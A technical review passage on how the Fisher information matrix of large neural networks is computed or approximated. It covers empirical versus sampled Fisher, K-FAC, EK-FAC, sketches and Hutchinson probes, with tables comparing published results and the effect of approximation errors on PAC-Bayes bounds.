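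Jia and Su applied their penalty only after the first learning-rate drop, because it caused large numerical errors early in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that their own penalty lost much of its benefit if it started late. The methods use different labels and learning rates, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to attribute both sets of gains to the same effect of the Fisher matrix.

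## Computing the matrix for large networks

The Fisher matrix of a network with a million weights has 10^12 entries, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Memory grows with the square of the number of weights, so even a small network's matrix can be too large for a computer to hold. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that computing Takeuchi's criterion exactly for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would take nearly 200 terabytes. Their ratio of weights to training images implies that the network has about 4.9 million weights. The criterion needs two matrices, one for curvature and one for gradient noise, and at that size each takes about 96 terabytes. For a language model with 7 billion weights, a single matrix would take about 200 million terabytes.

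However, none of the uses described so far needs every entry:

| What one needs from F | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | Elastic weight consolidation |
| Trace | Fisher penalty, Fisher width of a ball |
| Largest eigenvalue | Highest stable learning rate |
| Leading eigenvectors | Removing memorised text, finding the null space |
| Log-determinant of I + N s0² F | Description length, Bayesian evidence |
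| Inverse | Takeuchi's criterion, influence functions, Laplace noise |
| v^T F v for one vector v | Fisher-Rao norm, the information estimate of Wang and colleagues |

Several of these follow from products of F with a vector, which a program can compute without ever forming F. For a softmax classifier the product is

F v = (1/N) Σ_n J_n^T [diag(p_n) − p_n p_n^T] J_n v

The product is evaluated from right to left. The first step computes J_n v, the rate at which the K outputs change as the weights move along v. The small K-by-K matrix in brackets then multiplies this vector, and a backward pass through the network multiplies the result by J_n^T. The whole product takes roughly as much computation as two gradients per example and uses memory for only a few vectors of length d. It also averages over the labels exactly, for any number of classes.

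The diagonal is harder to compute this way because it would take one product per weight. The usual method is to square gradients instead, and the result then depends on which labels are used.

### Exact, sampled and empirical labels

The i-th diagonal entry is

F_ii = average over x of Σ_y p_w(y|x) (∂ log p_w(y|x) / ∂w_i)²

Computing this sum exactly takes one backward pass per class for every input. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is 500,000 passes, which is practical for a small network. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens makes the exact computation infeasible.

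A estimate that needs less computation draws one label per input from the model's predictions and squares the gradient for that label. The average of this estimate is exactly F_ii. The empirical Fisher uses the training label instead. Kunstner and colleagues point out that both take the same amount of computation, and suspect that people avoid the sampled version mainly because deep-learning libraries make it inconvenient.

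The difference can be large. Suppose a logistic regression gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.01 for the correct label and −0.99 for the wrong one. The exact Fisher information about the logit is therefore

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The empirical Fisher contains only the correct label's term, 0.01² = 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of 99. In general the factor is p/(1 − p), so the error grows with confidence. The error also distorts comparisons between networks. For two networks with confidences of 0.9 and 0.99, the true values differ by a factor of about 9, but the empirical values differ by a factor of 100.

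If the model's confidence were justified, one such example in a hundred would have the other label and contribute 0.9801, and the average would match F. But if the network has fitted its whole training set, the set contains no such example. In regression, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual, so at a perfect fit it is zero, whereas F equals the Hessian.

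The empirical Fisher can also be far from F when a model classifies accurately. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data that violated the model's assumption of equal covariances in the two classes. These models classified at least 85 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the one whose assumptions held, but their empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum. In their experiments, gradient steps rescaled with the empirical Fisher could point in nearly the opposite direction to those rescaled with F. They recommend F for virtually all uses that need curvature, and Martens likewise considers the empirical Fisher much less useful for that purpose. The empirical Fisher is the right choice for estimating gradient noise, as in the C of Takeuchi's criterion.

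### Effects on continual learning

Elastic weight consolidation needs only the diagonal, which makes it a convenient test. The original paper did not say how to compute it, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions found in papers and public code. The harder of the two benchmarks split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, with 30 runs per version:

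| How the diagonal was computed | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, on all images | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exactly, on 500 images | 84.6% | 668 |
| One sampled label per image | 83.8% | 817 |
| Training labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 |
| Training labels, squaring whole-batch gradients | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, and recommends saving time by using fewer images while keeping the sum over labels exact. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, and the largest gap between the exact and approximate versions is 1.6 points, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. On the easier MNIST benchmark, all five versions reached about 99 per cent.

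The versions differed more clearly in how strong the penalty had to be. Van de Ven thinks the most common method is probably squaring whole-batch gradients, because popular libraries do this. It required a penalty coefficient orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Averaging 128 unrelated gradients before squaring makes the result about 128 times smaller, and the empirical Fisher adds its own error. (The printed formula adds the gradients instead of averaging them, which would make the result larger, so the code probably averaged.) A penalty strength copied from another paper can therefore be far off, even if both methods are called "the Fisher".

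The batch shortcut is easy to correct when labels are sampled, because the cross terms between examples cancel on average, as they do in the Fisher penalty. Squaring the sum of the gradients and dividing by the batch size gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of the diagonal.

### Sampling noise

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. In the logistic regression above, a single sampled label gives 0.0001 in 99 per cent of draws and 0.9801 in the rest. The standard deviation is 0.0975, about ten times the true value. If all inputs were like this one, it would take about 9,700 inputs to bring the standard error of the sampled estimate down to 10 per cent, while the exact sum would take only one. Noise of this size may partly explain why, in van de Ven's CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has 10,000 images per task, 500 exact computations did at least as well as 10,000 sampled ones.

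Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, split the variance into two parts. With n inputs and m sampled labels for each,

variance of the estimate = (1/n) × (variance of F_ii(x) across inputs) + (1/(nm)) × (average variance from sampling one label)

where F_ii(x) is the contribution of input x. Drawing more labels per input reduces only the second part, and exact sums remove it. Soen and Sun note that this part disappears as the predictions become certain. It does in absolute terms, but F_ii shrinks even faster than the standard deviation, so the relative error grows, as the logistic regression shows.

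They also study an estimator that averages the negative second derivative of the log-probability, again with labels drawn from the model. Its variance depends on how sharply the outputs curve as the weight changes, while the squared-gradient estimator's variance depends on the fourth power of the outputs' slope. The outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so the second-derivative estimator has no label noise there. However, it is biased for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump where a unit switches on.

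In a four-layer sigmoid network trained on MNIST, squared gradients had the lower variance of the two estimators in the first three layers, but their own variance was highest in the last layer. Soen and Sun recommend choosing the estimator layer by layer. For regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, labels don't need to be sampled, because F_ii is the average squared slope of the outputs. An estimate from a single sampled label would have a standard deviation 1.4 times the true value.

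Noise harms an estimate of the log-determinant more than an estimate of the trace. The average of the outer products of n sampled gradients has rank at most n, so it misses most directions if n is small. If a thousand directions each have a_i = N s0² f_i = 100, half the log-determinant of I + N s0² F is 2,308 nats. An estimate of F from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so with the same trace it gives at most 345 nats. The log-determinant is concave, so errors that average to zero in the matrix always lower its expected value. They also raise the expected largest eigenvalue.

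### The diagonal and the layer blocks

Keeping only the diagonal reduces storage from d² numbers to d and makes the matrix easy to invert, but it discards all dependence between weights. Keeping one block per layer preserves only the dependence between weights in the same layer.

Naganuma and colleagues compared both with the full matrices on networks of at most a few hundred weights. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting estimate of Takeuchi's criterion and the generalisation gap:

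| Network | Full matrices | Layer blocks | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.31 |
| 3 layers | −0.62 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| 3 layers with skip connections | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| 3 linear layers | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 3 linear layers with skip connections | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Dropping the terms between layers changed the correlation little, but dropping those within layers reversed its sign for two of the three nonlinear networks. The paper's general conclusion that approximation hardly affects the correlation is therefore too optimistic. Its tests on large networks could use only the diagonal or the ratio of traces.

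In modern networks, layer blocks are still far too big to store. A layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 2.8 × 10^14 entries and fills about 1,100 terabytes.

### Kronecker factors

K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, compresses each block by using the form of a layer's gradient. Write a for the activations entering the layer and δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is δ_i a_j. As *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) sets out, the gradient for the whole layer, written as one long vector, is the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ, the list of all products of an entry of a with an entry of δ. The layer's block of F is therefore the average of aa^T ⊗ δδ^T. K-FAC replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages:

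F_layer ≈ A ⊗ G, with A = E[aa^T] and G = E[δδ^T]

For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, A and G have 3.4 × 10^7 entries together, only twice as many as the diagonal. The algebra also takes less computation, because the inverse of A ⊗ G is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, and the eigenvalues of A ⊗ G are all the products of an eigenvalue of A with one of G. A log-determinant over 16.8 million directions therefore requires solving only two 4,096-by-4,096 eigenvalue problems.

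K-FAC's approximation is exact if the entries of aa^T are uncorrelated with those of δδ^T, but this need not hold in real networks. For example, a single weight's input might be 1 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, while δ is ±1 for half of the images and 0 for the rest. K-FAC gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 regardless of which images are in each half. The true value is 1/2 if the input and δ are nonzero on the same images, and 0 if they are nonzero on opposite halves.

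*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) compares tasks by the cosine between their empirical Fisher matrices for a network's output layer. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, the cosine computed from Kronecker factors was negatively correlated with the exact one, so the approximation tended to rank pairs of tasks in the wrong order. Layers that apply the same weights at many positions, such as those in a transformer, complicate the approximation further because their gradient is a sum of Kronecker products over the positions.

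Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ G but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector u, which equals u^T F u. Storing the new eigenvalues takes another 1.7 × 10^7 numbers for the example layer. The resulting approximation has the correct trace, and in the one-weight example it gives the right answer in both cases. It still ignores correlations between gradient components along different eigenvectors. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the choice among these methods as a trade-off between accuracy, memory and computation, and uses the diagonal.

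The determinant of a matrix without negative eigenvalues is at most the product of its diagonal entries, whichever coordinate axes are used. An exact diagonal, exact layer blocks and EK-FAC with exactly measured eigenvalues therefore never underestimate the log-determinant of I + N s0² F, which is used to compute description lengths. Plain K-FAC lacks the eigenvalue correction and can err in either direction.

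### Sums of Kronecker products

K-FAC also discards the Fisher matrix entries that link weights in different layers. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, keep some of this information by reshaping the gradient of several layers into one large matrix and approximating the empirical Fisher by a sum of r Kronecker products. They then replace the diagonal with its exact values. Memory grows linearly with the number of weights, at about 2r numbers per weight.

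They checked the method on a two-layer network with 8,000 weights, small enough to compute the true Hessian. With r = 16, the approximation explained 42.3 per cent of the Hessian's squared entries, or 29.9 per cent without the exact diagonal. With r = 1, it explained 17.8 per cent with the exact diagonal and 3.2 per cent without it. Even in the best version, the Frobenius norm of the error is 76 per cent of the Hessian's. Some of the error may come from using the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian, and increasing r would not remove that part.

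Such a rough approximation can still be good enough to rank parts of a network. In four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights, compressing the layers with the largest estimated values generally did the most damage. Rounding the value projections (one of the weight matrices in an attention layer) to 4 bits did the most harm per weight in three of the four models. A log-determinant is more sensitive to approximation errors because it adds them up in all directions.

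### Leading eigenvectors and sketches

The Lanczos method finds the largest eigenvalues using only products of F with vectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by F, removes the components along all earlier vectors, and repeats. After k steps, F restricted to these k vectors is a k-by-k matrix whose largest eigenvalues quickly approach those of F as k grows. Storing the vectors takes kd numbers, or 4 gigabytes for 100 vectors and 10 million weights.

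Sketching reduces this memory use with random projections, which approximately preserve lengths and angles. Sketched Lanczos compresses each long vector to a few thousand numbers, discards the original, and makes the compressed vectors orthogonal at the end. These vectors are enough to estimate how much of a new input's gradient lies outside the leading directions. A large component outside them is a sign that the training data do not determine the prediction.

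Sweeney's FisherSketch applies the same idea to output layers. With the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, even the G factor of K-FAC would take about 61 gibibytes. FisherSketch passes once through the data and keeps a summary of 4,096 numbers per task, or 16 kilobytes, which can be used to estimate the cosine between two tasks' Fisher matrices. In one experiment the prompts were identical and only the label words differed, so comparing activations picked the best source task 20 per cent of the time, no more often than chance, while FisherSketch picked it 66.7 per cent of the time. The summary is designed for comparing tasks and does not provide a determinant or an inverse.

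A few leading eigenvectors are often a poor basis for a description length. Suppose F has one eigenvalue of 1 and ten thousand of 0.0001, with N = 10,000 and s0 = 1. The top eigenvector accounts for half of the trace but contributes only 4.6 nats to half the log-determinant, while the others contribute 3,466. Since ln(1 + a) is at most a, the trace limits what the omitted directions can add:

omitted part ≤ (N s0²/2) × (tr F − sum of the eigenvalues found)

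In this example the limit is 5,000 nats. It is not tight, but it is much safer than treating the omitted part as zero.

Inverses have the same weakness, because small eigenvalues dominate them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested methods for estimating influence functions on a small language model with about 1.6 million weights in the layers analysed. Arnoldi, a relative of Lanczos that keeps the dominant eigenvectors, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC.

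### Random probes

Products with F also give the trace, through Hutchinson's method. If the entries of a vector z are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of z^T F z is exactly tr F, because the off-diagonal terms average to zero. In the two-weight product model at (1, 1), every entry of F is 1, so z^T F z is either 4 or 0 with equal probability, and its average is 2, the trace of F.

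The number of probes needed depends on the spectrum. If k equal eigenvalues make up the trace and their eigenvectors are spread over many weights, a single probe has a relative error of about √(2/k). The error is 4 per cent for a thousand such eigenvalues and 141 per cent for one, in which case reducing it to 10 per cent takes 200 probes. Networks with a few dominant eigenvalues are closer to the single-eigenvalue case. A common remedy is to find the leading eigenvectors with Lanczos and probe only the remainder.

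For F, averaging the squared lengths of gradients with sampled labels gives the trace without any probes, so Hutchinson's method is more useful for the Hessian. In Naganuma and colleagues' timing table, estimating Takeuchi's ratio for VGG-16 took 61 seconds with Hutchinson probes of the Hessian and 11 seconds with F. (Their text describes the Hutchinson version as 10 to 25 per cent faster for this network, which contradicts the table.)

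A log-determinant is also a trace, since ln det M = tr(ln M). One can therefore start a Lanczos run from each random probe z and use the resulting small matrix to estimate z^T ln(I + N s0² F) z. In exact arithmetic, stopping the run early can only make this estimate too high, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of probes.

With 30 probes of 50 steps each, the method needs 1,500 matrix-vector products. If every product uses the whole training set, this takes about as much computation as 3,000 epochs of training. Using a subset takes less computation but changes the result, because 1,000 images in ten classes allow at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues.

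Rougher estimates take little enough computation to monitor during training. Besides estimating Takeuchi's criterion, the COCKPIT tool of Schneider and colleagues computes the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue from the current batch. Training with all its measurements switched on takes well under twice as long as training without them.

### The largest models

The largest computations have been for influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Later work has mostly used smaller models with public weights. *Usable XAI* (2024), for example, ran EK-FAC on four such models.

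| Work | Method | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | EK-FAC | 52 billion |
| *Usable XAI*, 2024 | EK-FAC | 13 billion |
| Merullo and colleagues, 2025 | K-FAC on selected layers | 7 billion |
| Sweeney, 2026 | Sketch of the output layer | 8 billion |
| Yusupov and colleagues, 2026 | Sum of Kronecker products | 7 billion |

None of these projects used the matrix to compute a generalisation bound, and settings that suit influence functions may not suit a bound. For example, Grosse and colleagues damped the matrix before inverting it, adding a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. In a description length, the prior determines the corresponding constant, 1/(N s0²). For the five eigenvalues used earlier (1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001 and 0), with N = 10,000 and s0 = 1, that constant is 0.0001 and the effective number of parameters is 2.5. Using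 a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, 0.02, instead would reduce the effective number to 1.3.

### What approximation does to a guarantee

A PAC-Bayes bound does not require an accurate Fisher matrix, because the theorem holds for every distribution Q over the weights. One can set the noise covariance using a diagonal approximation, K-FAC or even a guess, provided that the KL divergence is computed for the noise actually used and the training error is measured with that noise added to the weights. With Kronecker factors, the KL divergence has a closed form, and drawing noisy weights requires only rotating and rescaling random numbers.

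The training error is best measured on actual draws of the weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did. With 99 per cent confidence, 1,000 independent draws of weights and a training example estimate the average error rate to within 5.1 percentage points, and 150,000 draws to within 0.4 points. This margin has to be added to the measured training error, and the 1 per cent chance that the estimate is off by more has to be added to the bound's own chance of failure.

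A bad approximation makes the bound looser. Consider one direction with a true value of a = N s0² f = 100, and let â be the estimate used to set the noise. The noise variance is then s0²/(1 + â), and if the loss is quadratic, the direction costs

(1/2) [ (1 + a)/(1 + â) − 1 + ln(1 + â) ]

nats in description length and extra training loss together. The table compares this total with the figure one would get by putting the estimate into the formula (1/2) ln(1 + â) without measuring the noisy network's loss:

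| Estimate â | Actual cost (nats) | Cost read off the estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 times too small) | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 (correct) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 (100 times too large) | 4.1 | 4.6 |

An underestimate of this size, similar to the empirical Fisher's error at 99 per cent confidence, produces too much noise. This raises the measured training loss by about 25 nats, so the bound becomes much looser but remains valid. An overestimate adds less than 2 nats, so it is better to overestimate F when in doubt.

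The last column is not protected in this way. The same underestimate makes the cost look almost seven times smaller than the best achievable value, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. This problem affects any measure computed directly from an estimated determinant, including Jia and Su's log-determinant and the effective dimension of Abbas and colleagues. Such an estimate may still rank networks well, but it provides no guarantee.

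A formula that contains the log-determinant of F itself, such as the bound for linear models, can still give a guarantee if the approximation never underestimates the log-determinant. Two approximations meet this condition: the exact diagonal of F, and the leading eigenvalues combined with an upper limit on the rest from the trace. Both must use exact sums over labels and all the training inputs, because noise from sampled labels or a subset of the data can push the result below the true value.
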